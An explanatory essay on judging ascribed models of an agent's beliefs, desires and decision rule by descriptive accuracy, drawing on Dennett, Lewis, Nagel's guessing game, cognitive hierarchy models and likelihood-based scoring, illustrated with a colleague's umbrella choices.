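# Descriptive accuracy as the criterion for choosing a model of another agent's mind

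## What does it mean to ascribe a model of a mind to another agent?

People explain and predict what others do by ascribing to them beliefs, desires, and some way of using both to make decisions. Philosophers of mind ask what such an ascription consists of and when it is correct. Economists make the same kind of ascription using numbers. An *agent* is whatever receives the ascription, usually a person but sometimes an animal, company or machine. Several ascriptions often fit the same behavior, so the observer needs a criterion for choosing among them. One candidate is *descriptive accuracy*, or how well the ascription predicts what the agent actually does.

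Suppose a colleague takes an umbrella to work on seven of ten grey mornings, and the mornings are alike as far as anyone can tell, with the same sky and forecast. What does she believe about the weather, what does she want, and how does she decide?

### Credences, utilities and a decision rule

An *ascribed model* of an agent consists of her credences, her utility function and a decision rule. Her *credences* are her degrees of belief, written as probabilities, so a credence of 0.6 in rain means she thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. Her *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much she values it. The *decision rule* takes her credences and utilities and returns a probability for each action open to her. The model must give these probabilities in every situation it covers.

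The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a worked umbrella decision whose numbers will do for the colleague:

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Someone who always picks the act with the higher expected utility will take the umbrella.

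Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure. This includes preferences between gambles, so the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. If the utilities are changed to 8 for dry and unencumbered, 4 for dry but encumbered and 2 for wet, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. An observer who knows only how the colleague ranks the outcomes therefore cannot predict whether she will take the umbrella. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding seven would not change any choice.

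Decision theory is closer to ordinary talk than it looks. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the case of Franz, who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. They describe economic decision theory as a more scientific reconstruction of that everyday reasoning, which philosophers call *folk psychology*. The philosopher David Lewis (1974) took the same view in *Radical Interpretation*, that decision theory, without its frills, only systematises platitudes about belief, desire and choice.

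A model of this kind also covers mornings that nobody has observed. With the utilities in the table, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p) when the colleague's credence in rain is p, and taking it is always worth 5. A colleague who maximises expected utility therefore takes it whenever p is above one half. That is a *policy*, a full rule for what an agent does in each situation, including situations that never come about. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's theory, uses a closely related idea, evidence-counterfactual dispositions, which are how the agent would behave given different sequences of evidence. In the simplified version Elliott takes from Lewis, the agent starts with a probability distribution P and a utility function U. When she receives evidence e, she updates P by conditioning on e, then does whatever has the highest expected utility by the new probabilities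 and U. Credences, utilities and a rule therefore determine what she would do given any sequence of evidence.

### Three models of ten mornings

Here are three things an observer might write down about the colleague.

The *ideal chooser* has a credence of 0.6 in rain and the utilities in the table, and always maximises expected utility. On this model, she takes the umbrella every grey morning with probability 1. But she left it at home three times, which could not have happened if the model were exactly right.

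The *noisy chooser* has the same credences and utilities but a different decision rule, under which she does the better thing with probability 0.7 and the other thing with probability 0.3. The model doesn't specify why she slips; she might forget, or be late for the train. An observer using it would expect her to take the umbrella on about seven grey mornings in ten, but couldn't predict which seven. On a bright day, when her credence in rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella is worth 9 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it with probability 0.7. That is probably too crude, since few people carry an umbrella on three bright days in ten. A better noisy rule would make slips rarer as the stakes grow.

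The last candidate is a *bare list* of the ten mornings: Monday umbrella, Tuesday umbrella, Wednesday none, and so on. It matches every morning on record, but it contains no credences or utilities and gives no probability to anything on the eleventh morning. Strictly speaking, it is therefore a record of behaviour and not a model of a mind. It belongs in the comparison because an observer who asked only for a perfect match with the past would have to prefer it. A statistician would compare the ideal and the noisy chooser by the probability each gives to the ten mornings as they happened.

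### Grounds for preferring a model

An observer might prefer one of these models to another on descriptive or normative grounds. The *descriptive* ground is that the model predicts the colleague's actions, both those the observer has seen and, more importantly, her future ones. The *normative* ground is that the model represents her as reasonable, meaning that she believes, wants or does what she ought to. An observer who chooses on this ground will tend to favor the ideal chooser, and will treat the three mornings without an umbrella as lapses or look for a reason behind them (maybe she had left it at the office the night before). Philosophers call the most famous rule of this type the principle of charity.

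The *causal* ground is that the model matches the processes inside the agent that produce her behavior. Suppose the colleague never thinks about rain in the morning and takes the umbrella only if it is by the door, which it is on seven mornings in ten. An observer who never sees her hallway may do no better than the noisy chooser's figure of 0.7, but the colleague never weighs wet clothes against full hands. By the causal ground, the noisy chooser is therefore the wrong model, however well it predicts.

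The "processes inside the agent" may be mental rather than neural. Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that beliefs and preferences are real phenomena, on a par with the electrons of physics. They contrast it with *behaviourism*, on which mental states in economic theory only re-describe what people do. They also reject the proposal that economists should explain choices by brain processes. On their view, a model of the colleague should be true of her mind but need not describe her brain.

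Writers on decision theory draw similar distinctions under somewhat different labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory: as an account of how people should decide, as an account of how they do decide, and as a tool that predicts their choices correctly but may misdescribe their psychology. The predictive use corresponds to the descriptive ground, and the account of how people do decide is closer to the causal ground. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, adds a use in which the agent herself works through the theory to reach a decision, and points out that a theory could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide for making them, if most people do better with simple rules of thumb.

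In practice, observers mix these grounds. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional strategy, or *intentional stance*. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate. With the colleague, the observer would start with the ideal chooser and move to something like the noisy one after she has turned up soaked a few times. At every step, the observer uses a standard of what she ought to think in order to predict what she will do.

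### Finding out and making true

Suppose the observer concludes that the colleague's credence in rain is 0.6. We can ask how the observer found this out, and the evidence will include which mornings she carried an umbrella and perhaps a conversation with her. We can also ask what makes it true that her credence is 0.6 rather than 0.8, or that she has a credence at all. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the other.

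Dietrich and List accuse the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Gul and Pesendorfer had argued that economists should test their theories only against evidence about people's choices. They had also argued that an economic theory's content consists entirely of its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. Dietrich and List dispute the restriction on evidence, but add that the claim about content wouldn't follow even if the restriction were correct. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, the colleague's umbrella on grey mornings could be the only evidence anyone has of the colleague's beliefs without being what those beliefs consist of. This reasoning seems right, though it leaves open what the beliefs are.

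Other philosophers deliberately connect the question of how to find out whether a system has beliefs with the question of what it is to have them. Dennett holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting the intentional strategy and can confirm it only by seeing the strategy succeed. He also holds that being a believer just is being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively, so for him predictive success answers both questions.

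The question about truth appears in its purest form in the problem of *radical interpretation*, which is to work out what someone believes, wants and means from facts that do not already mention any of these. The problem grew out of a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out at length. A translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language, hears "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and has to build a dictionary from the sentences the speaker assents to and dissents from. Quine concluded that rival dictionaries would fit all the evidence equally well, and that there is no determinate meaning for the translator to find, however skilled. Donald Davidson, his student, named the problem and widened it, so that the interpreter must work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of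 her sentences together.

Lewis starts with P, the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in him, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among these facts. The task is to work out from P what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Nobody could do this, and Lewis says it is not a real-life task. He is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone might discover what Karl thinks. He uses the all-knowing interpreter who reasons from P to Karl's mind only to dramatise that question.

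The question presupposes what Lewis calls a minimal materialism, on which two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. If P leaves two readings of Karl equally correct, no further fact decides between them, and his mind is to that extent indeterminate. Our common-sense theory of persons connects P to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, and Lewis breaks that theory into six principles. Under his Rationalization Principle, the one closest to decision theory, the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl should make whatever he does an act with the highest expected utility. Taken strictly, this would require attitudes on which the colleague was right to leave her umbrella on each of the three mornings she left it. Lewis asks only that the ascriptions conform to his principles "for the most part, more or less".

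Elliott argues that Lewis rejected the view that having certain beliefs just consists in behaving in a way that those beliefs would best rationalise, although many critics have read him that way. In a later letter, Lewis even called his own 1974 paper too behaviouristic. In his considered theory, beliefs and desires are inner states, and a state is a desire for fame because of the causal role it typically plays in creatures of Karl's kind. Karl might therefore want fame even if nothing in his own conduct, taken alone, would lead an interpreter to say so. On this theory, an ascription is true partly because it matches the inner causes of behaviour.

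### What may count as evidence

The most obvious evidence about the colleague is what she has done, but an observer must describe it carefully. Lewis distinguishes raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along certain trajectories, from behaviour that one can describe only by referring to the agent's intentions, such as signing a cheque. An observer who records that the colleague took precautions against rain, rather than that her hand closed round an umbrella handle, has already interpreted her behaviour and so assumed part of what they are trying to find out.

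A model of her mind also covers what she would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Elliott's example is a fear of clowns. Karl might have this fear by being in a state that would make him run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never meets a clown. The disposition is still part of what the fear is. Similarly, the ten grey mornings don't show what she would do on a bright one. A colleague who carries an umbrella because she worries about rain and one who carries it to lean on at the bus stop could behave identically on all ten mornings, but they would act differently on the first clear day. Lewis includes such facts by putting counterfactual dependences into P. Elliott notes, though, that the Rationalization Principle of 1974 covers only Karl's behaviour, and that Lewis added dispositions to act on other evidence when he restated the theory elsewhere. An ordinary observer has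 to infer these dispositions from recorded acts or wait for a clear day to observe what she does.

The colleague can also talk, and theorists disagree about whether what she says should count as evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer would exclude it from the tests of an economic theory. Dietrich and List see no principled reason to exclude either speech or physiological measurements. Lewis admits speech as evidence but gives it no special status. In the method he favours, the interpreter treats Karl's utterances as more behaviour to rationalise, and works out what they mean only after working out what Karl believes and wants.

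What a colleague says can reveal far more about her beliefs and desires than whether she carries an umbrella. Dennett imagines a diner who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and asks how anyone could ascribe so specific a desire to a creature that could not say it. But he also thinks that language forces people to be more definite than they were, as when a diner asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly, if the colleague is asked how likely she thought rain was this morning, she may say sixty per cent, even though she had no figure in mind until the question came.

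## Why should the model predict what the agent actually does?

Suppose the observer puts the colleague's credence in rain at 0.6 and a friend puts it at 0.9. They really disagree only if something about the colleague would differ depending on which of them is right. Her behaviour is the obvious way to settle the question, and there are three main arguments for using it. The first is that ascriptions of mental states need a standard of correctness, and that this standard is predictive success. The second is that beliefs and desires are partly a matter of what they cause, so a model that gets the effects wrong also gets the mind wrong. The third is that, in practice, someone whose plans depend on another person will do badly if she plans for an idealised version of that person.

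### Something for an ascription to answer to

Dennett compares ascribing beliefs to astrology. An astrologer takes someone's date and hour of birth, applies an algorithm and gets predictions about their life. When the predictions come true, it is by luck or because they were so vague that almost anything would have confirmed them. If astrology did work on some people, we could call them "astrological systems" and ask why it worked on them, but as far as anyone knows there are none. Ascribing beliefs also takes facts about a person and returns predictions, but these are specific enough to be wrong and are usually right.

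Dennett compares the procedure with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, the observer applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and the forces acting on it. From the *design stance*, she ignores the materials and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction may fail if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, in which case the observer has to return to the physical stance.

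Sometimes the observer can't work out the agent's design either, so she turns to the intentional stance. She first assumes that the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Someone who watched a friend load a gun, for example, will struggle to persuade anyone that she didn't know it was loaded. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the agent had reason to trust. The observer then ascribes desires, starting with those nearly everybody has, such as survival, food and comfort, and adding desires for whatever the agent believes is a means to them. Finally, she predicts that the agent will act on these beliefs and desires. The procedure ascribes the beliefs the agent ought to have, but the test of the result is whether the prediction comes true.

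Predictions based on an agent's beliefs and goals are often inexact. Dennett gives the example of predicting that a chess computer will not take your knight, because it knows that it would then lose its rook and it does not want that. A typical chess position has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are any good. An observer who treats the computer as trying to win may not be able to predict its next move, but she can rule out nearly all the legal moves.

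The same strategy works on a thermostat, which we can predict will turn off the boiler once it believes that the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett argues that ascribing beliefs and desires to a lectern, however, gives us no new predictive power. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that, if rational, it will stay put. But we already knew that it wouldn't move, and we made up the beliefs and desires to match. Descriptive accuracy therefore has to mean more than agreement with what the observer already knew.

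But an engineer can also predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, and asked whether people would then be believers only to less intelligent observers. Dennett thinks not, because Martians who saw only particles would miss how different movements can amount to the same action. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move on the dial when he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

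Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the way. How well the intentional stance would work is an objective fact, even though the observer chooses whether to adopt it.

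Dennett relies on this fact when he equates being a believer with being predictable in this way. He also holds that believing a proposition is nothing more than having it appear as a belief in the most predictive interpretation. On this view, the thermostat barely qualifies as a believer. It has about half a dozen possible beliefs, and they are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As it gains the ability to see shivering occupants, infer from geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations fit. Dennett thinks people differ from the thermostat enormously, but only in degree.

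If he is right, we can settle the dispute between 0.6 and 0.9 by finding out which figure belongs to the more predictive model. If two models predict about equally well, and better than any others, there may be no further fact about which is correct. A strong realist would say instead that a belief is like a virus, which the colleague either has or doesn't, and that her behaviour is a symptom. Evidence from a good enough brain science could then override any model based on her behaviour, and the only reason to judge models by descriptive accuracy would be that behaviour is the best evidence most observers have.

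Dennett admits that his position had won few converts, but a more modest argument doesn't depend on it. Whatever beliefs turn out to be, an ascription that is compatible with anything the agent might do is useless for predicting what the agent will do.

### What beliefs and desires cause

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, takes beliefs and desires to be inner states, as the realist does, but he ties them to behaviour. He argues that a state can hardly count as an intention to raise one's hand unless it usually makes the hand rise. Similarly, a state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. If scientists found a state that had no tendency to raise anyone's hand, they would conclude that it was some other state, not that intentions to raise one's hand have no effect.

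Elliott explains Lewis's idea by analogy with temperature. Some bodies are hotter than others whether or not anyone uses numbers, and we assign numbers so that the relations between them mirror the relations between temperatures. Similarly, an interpreter assigns contents to someone's states as labels for tracking their causes and effects. If one state normally leads to more coffee-seeking than another, then, other things being equal, the interpreter should label it with a higher utility for having coffee. Labels unrelated to coffee-seeking would be like a temperature scale whose numbers rose and fell at random as a kettle warmed.

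Lewis turns this into a *principle of fit* for the simplified agent met earlier, who updates her credences P on her evidence e and then maximises expected utility. Here P and U assign their numbers to possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The value of a piece of behaviour b is the average utility of the worlds, weighted by their probability given e and b:

V(b | e) = Σ P(w | e, b) · U(w), where the sum runs over worlds w.

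P and U *fit* the agent if, for any evidence e (including evidence she will never receive), receiving e would put her in a state that causes behaviour with at least as high a value as any alternative.

With the utilities from the umbrella table, the model fits the colleague only if she takes the umbrella on grey mornings and leaves it on bright ones. If she also likes to lean on it at the bus stop, the observer could add 6 to the utility of every outcome in which she has it. Taking it is then worth 11 in any weather, more than she could get by leaving it, so this second model fits her only if she takes it on bright mornings too.

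An observer can rationalise any single act by adjusting the beliefs and desires behind it, so fit may seem too easy to achieve. Suppose the colleague leaves her umbrella at home on a grey Tuesday. Perhaps her credence in rain was only 0.3, so that leaving it was worth 7 and taking it 5. Perhaps her credence was 0.6 but she values being dry and unencumbered at 15, so that leaving it was worth 6, still more than taking it. Or perhaps she values every outcome equally, in which case any act would have had the maximum expected value.

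Tuesday alone can't rule out any of these, but the other mornings help. The first two repairs predict that she will leave the umbrella every grey morning, but she took it on seven out of ten. The third fits all ten mornings only because it would fit anything she did, so it predicts nothing. The observer could also give her a different credence each morning, without any sign that her evidence had changed, but that would only be a list of the ten mornings with probabilities attached, and it wouldn't predict what she does on the eleventh.

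Descriptive accuracy narrows the choice of model only when tested against many acts, preferably in many kinds of circumstances. Dennett borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer ciphertext makes it less likely that two unrelated decipherings will both work. But Lewis argues that some perverse interpretations of an agent would fit all possible evidence, so he adds further principles.

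Taken literally, the simplified principle also requires people to be more rational than they are. Lewis calls his simplifications "dire", and one of them is ignoring the limits of the agent's logical competence. His actual theory requires people to be only more or less rational, so a model in which the colleague wants to stay dry could be right even if she sometimes forgets her umbrella.

Lewis's theory also allows the right model of a person to fail to predict what she does. Someone with a paralysed arm, for instance, can intend to raise it although it never moves, because the same state typically causes other people to raise their arms. Predictive failure still counts heavily against a model for Lewis. A model must also fit more than behaviour. As Elliott reconstructs the full principle, when new evidence moves the agent into a new state, the updated P and U must describe that state too.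 A model could therefore predict everything the colleague does without being true, because it could be wrong about how one state of her mind leads to the next.

### Plans that depend on other people

In the *guessing game*, unlike in the cases so far, the observer has something to lose. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the mean. To win, a player has to predict what the others will guess.

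Players who are perfectly rational, and who know this about one another, will all guess 0. The mean can't be more than 100, so there is no point in guessing above 66.7. If nobody does, the mean can't be more than 66.7, and there is no point in guessing above 44.4. The next two limits are 29.6 and 19.8, and repeating this reasoning eventually rules out every number except 0. Everyone guessing 0 is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own.

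Suppose the mean is 36. The winning guess is 24, and a player who guessed 0 did worse than anyone who guessed between 1 and 47. (Her own guess affects the mean, so if fifteen other players average 36, her best guess is about 23.5.) She was right about what ideal players would guess, but the actual players guessed much higher on average.

A mean of 36 is realistic. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people who could not communicate. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. In the first of four rounds, the average guess was 27.05 in the three groups that aimed at half the mean, 36.73 in the four that aimed at two thirds of it, and 60.12 in the three that aimed at four thirds. Nobody in the half or two-thirds groups guessed 0, and only 6 per cent guessed below 10.

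Nagel's explanation is that people reason for only a few steps. A player at step 0 guesses 50, the average of a random guess and also a number that stands out. A player at step 1 expects the others to average 50 and guesses two thirds of that, 33.3. A player at step 2 expects the others to be at step 1 and guesses 22.2. This is now called *level-k* reasoning, where k is the number of steps.

In the half and two-thirds groups, almost half of the first-round guesses fell near step 1 or step 2, with few in between, and no more than 10 per cent reached step 3 or beyond. The best guess across the two-thirds groups was about 25, which Nagel's classification puts at step 2. A player therefore did best by reasoning slightly further than most others, and would have lost by reasoning all the way to 0. A guess of 22 doesn't prove that someone took exactly two steps, but Nagel reports that the players'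 written comments seemed to support the model.

Guesses fall towards the ideal model's prediction of 0 when the same people play again. The two-thirds groups had mean guesses between 32.9 and 39.7 in the first round and between 3.2 and 16.7 in the fourth. In the half groups, more than half of the fourth-round guesses were below 1. An observer who cares about descriptive accuracy can switch to the ideal model once it becomes accurate. But the ideal model makes the same prediction in every round, so she can't use it to decide when to switch. Zero was never the best guess in any of these groups, even in the last round. In the group whose mean was 16.7, the target was about 11.

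It's also doubtful that the players were becoming ideal reasoners, because the most common choice remained about two steps below the previous round's mean. Nagel found that a simpler rule explained the changes better. Players tended to cut more from the previous mean if they had cut too little the last time, and less if they had cut too much. On average, this rule matched 73 per cent of the changes by players who had won nothing.

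The groups that aimed at four thirds of the mean raise a different problem for the ideal model. Everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100 are both equilibria, so equilibrium reasoning alone can't determine which to expect. Players who start at 50 and reason one or two steps will move up, to 66.7 or 88.9. The actual guesses also rose, and by the fourth round 68 per cent were at 100.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, turned the idea of limited steps into a model that also predicts play in other games. Players at step 0 choose at random. A player at any higher step thinks everyone else is at a lower step, and she knows the relative numbers of players at those steps. The share of players at step k follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps.

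With τ = 1.5, about 22 per cent of players are at step 0, 33 per cent at step 1, 25 per cent at step 2 and 13 per cent at step 3. A step-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to average 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. She therefore expects a mean of 40 and guesses 26.7, rather than the 22.2 that Nagel's model predicts.

The best-fitting value of τ for Nagel's two-thirds groups was 1.1, which gave a predicted mean of 36.9. Camerer and colleagues give the actual mean as 37.2, slightly above Nagel's own figure. This match is unimpressive because they chose τ to produce it. The spread of the guesses is a better test because they didn't use it in the fitting. The model did well there too, predicting a standard deviation of 19.4 when the actual one was 20.0. It did worse on the most common guess, predicting 34 when the actual one was 25.

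Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, τ had a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61, but it varied a lot between groups. It was 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists, whose average guess was still 19.1. Hahn, Goswami and Mela conclude from earlier studies of similar games that people seldom play as formal game theory predicts, and that they differ too much in how they think for one uniform model to describe them all.

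A harder test is to predict choices in games that were not used to estimate τ. Camerer and colleagues used five further sets of data. Three consisted of *matrix games*, in which each player picks one of a few options from a table of payoffs. The fourth had 22 games in which players would randomise in equilibrium, and the fifth was a *market entry game*, in which 12 players decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. They predicted the choices in each set using a τ estimated from the other four. The average squared gap between predicted and actual choice frequencies was smaller than for Nash equilibrium in all five sets, though the difference was tiny in the market entry game (0.0046 against 0.0049 for Nash equilibrium).

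They also calculated what each forecast would be worth to a player. The table below shows what the players earned, followed by how much more someone would have earned by choosing the best response to each forecast. The "perfect forecast" gives the actual frequency of every choice. The payoffs are in experimental units, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Games | Actual earnings | Gain from a perfect forecast | Gain from the cognitive hierarchy forecast | Gain from the equilibrium forecast |
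|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, first set | 195 | 48 | 13 | 5 |
| Matrix games, second set | 586 | 78 | 55 | 30 |
| Matrix games, third set | 264 | 42 | 22 | 15 |
| Games with randomising equilibria | 328 | 380 | 132 | −17 |
| Market entry game | 118 | 58 | 10 | 2 |

This is the most direct evidence for the practical argument, since it measures what a player gains from a more accurate model. In all five sets of games, a player would have earned more by using the cognitive hierarchy forecast than the equilibrium forecast. In the set with randomising equilibria, a player who planned for ideal opponents would have earned less than the actual players did. In the other four sets, such a player would have earned more than the actual players, so an idealised model can still be useful when nothing better is available.

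Forecasts from the cognitive hierarchy model would also have earned players much less than perfect forecasts. In three of the five sets, they captured about a third or less of the possible gain. Camerer and colleagues describe one game with randomising equilibria in detail because the model's advantage over equilibrium there was typical of that set. In that game, 28 per cent of the players in one role took a certain option, whereas equilibrium predicted 67 per cent and the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 50 per cent.

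## How is descriptive accuracy measured?

Camerer and colleagues judged their forecasts by the squared difference between predicted and actual choice frequencies. That works when many people face the same choice. An observer who has watched one colleague on ten mornings needs a score for individual acts, usually the *log-likelihood*.

### Scoring the ten mornings

A model's *likelihood* is the probability it gives to everything that happened. The noisy chooser gives 0.7 to each of the seven mornings with the umbrella and 0.3 to each of the three without it, so its likelihood is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. Products like this soon become tiny, so statisticians take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum: 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.11. The best possible score is zero, and lower scores are worse.

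| Model | Probability of the umbrella | Log-likelihood of the ten mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | 0.7 | −6.11 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | −6.93 |
| Near-ideal chooser | 0.99 | −13.89 |
| Ideal chooser | 1 | minus infinity |
| Bare list | 1 on the seven mornings, 0 on the other three | 0 |

The near-ideal chooser scores much worse than a coin flip, even though it predicts the more common act correctly. It assigned a probability of only 0.01 to each morning without the umbrella, and each of those mornings adds a penalty of 4.61. The ideal chooser assigned them zero probability, so its penalty is infinite and later correct predictions cannot reduce it.

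An observer who finds an infinite penalty excessive can use squared error instead. This scores each morning by the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it. The ideal chooser's average error is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the coin and 0.21 for the noisy chooser. The ranking is the same, but the ideal chooser's correct predictions can now offset its wrong ones.

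Ten mornings of choices are weak evidence either way, because they are only 2.3 times as probable under the noisy-chooser model as under the coin model. If the colleague kept to seven mornings in ten for a hundred mornings, the ratio would be about 3,700.

### Mornings the model has not seen

The bare list's perfect score doesn't help predict the eleventh morning, and less extreme models can have a similar fault. Suppose the ten mornings were two working weeks, and the colleague left her umbrella at home on the first Wednesday, the second Tuesday and the second Friday. An observer could use a separate rate of taking the umbrella for each weekday, with 1 for Mondays and Thursdays and 0.5 for the other three days. This model scores −4.16, well above the noisy chooser, but its score falls to minus infinity if she leaves the umbrella at home on the third Monday.

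The weekday model has *overfitted*, meaning that it includes accidents of the sample as if they were regularities in the colleague's behaviour. The standard precaution is to test a model on *held-out behaviour*, acts that the observer set aside when fitting it. With only ten mornings, the observer can hold out one, fit the model to the other nine, score its prediction for the missing one, and repeat this for each morning. This is a form of *cross-validation*. Larger studies usually divide the data into ten parts and hold out one part at a time.

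The noisy chooser also scores worse under this test, because its rate of 0.7 came from the same ten mornings it was first tested on. When the observer holds out a morning with the umbrella, the rate in the other nine is 6/9. When the observer holds out a morning without it, the rate is 7/9, so the probability of no umbrella is 2/9. The total is −7.35, worse than the coin. Ten mornings are too few to learn the colleague's rate. With seventy umbrellas in a hundred mornings, the same procedure would give −62.1 for the fitted rate and −69.3 for the coin.

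Bayesian statisticians penalise flexible models in another way. Instead of choosing the best rate, they spread their credence over the possible rates before seeing any mornings, and average the likelihood over all of them. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally credible at the start, the average for a single unknown rate p is

∫ p⁷(1 − p)³ dp = 1/1320,

and its logarithm is −7.19. Doing the same for five separate weekday rates gives −7.57.

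| Model | Fitted to all ten mornings | Each morning predicted from the other nine | Averaged over the possible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −6.93 | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| One rate for every morning | −6.11 | −7.35 | −7.19 |
| One rate for each weekday | −4.16 | minus infinity | −7.57 |

Ranking the models by fit reverses the order in the other two columns. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) gives the usual explanation of the Bayesian penalty. A flexible model has many settings that fit badly, and an observer who spreads credence over all its settings must count the bad ones too. The penalty also applies to the bare list. There are 1,024 possible lists of ten mornings, and an observer with no reason to favour any of them would have given the true one a probability of 1/1024 in advance, which is the same as the coin's likelihood.

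An observer who chose 0.7 before the first morning, perhaps because they knew the colleague from an earlier job, could claim −6.11 without any deduction, because the deduction is for learning the rate from the mornings that the model is supposed to predict.

### How much there was to predict

Held-out scores are hard to interpret on their own. If an observer never sees the colleague's hallway, the noisy chooser may predict as well as any model could, even if its score looks poor. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare two forecasters who are each right 55 per cent of the time. That accuracy is excellent for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise or fall, but terrible for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions and masses of the sun and planets.

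Their measure, *completeness*, places a model between a naive forecast and the best forecast that anyone could make from the same information:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is an average error on held-out data. A model that does no better than the naive forecast scores 0, and a model that captures everything predictable scores 1.

They applied it to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who each valued the same 50 lotteries. Every lottery had two possible prizes (or losses), and the student gave its *certainty equivalent*, roughly the sure payment worth as much to them as the gamble. The naive forecast was the lottery's average payout. For the best possible forecast, they used a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the mean answer in the data used for fitting. The table resembles the bare list, but each row averages well over a hundred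 answers, so it can predict the next student's answer.

| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

*Cumulative prospect theory*, due to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, replaces the probability p of a prize with a weight,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

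where γ sets how curved the weighting is and δ how high. Another parameter bends the value of money. With the estimates in the 2019 paper, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.14 and a 90 per cent chance only about 0.61. A revised manuscript, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, gives the theory a completeness of 92 per cent.

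Most of the remaining error comes from students who valued the same lottery differently. Refining the theory can't remove it, because the theory uses only the prizes and their probabilities. To predict much more accurately, an observer needs to know something about each student, such as how they valued other lotteries.

A low error can also make a model look better than it is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips that would pass as random, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always guessing a probability of one half gives a squared error of 0.25. In their 2021 manuscript, a leading model of how people misjudge randomness reduced this error by only 0.0008. People's invented sequences were nearly as unpredictable as real ones, so this was still 14 per cent of the possible improvement.

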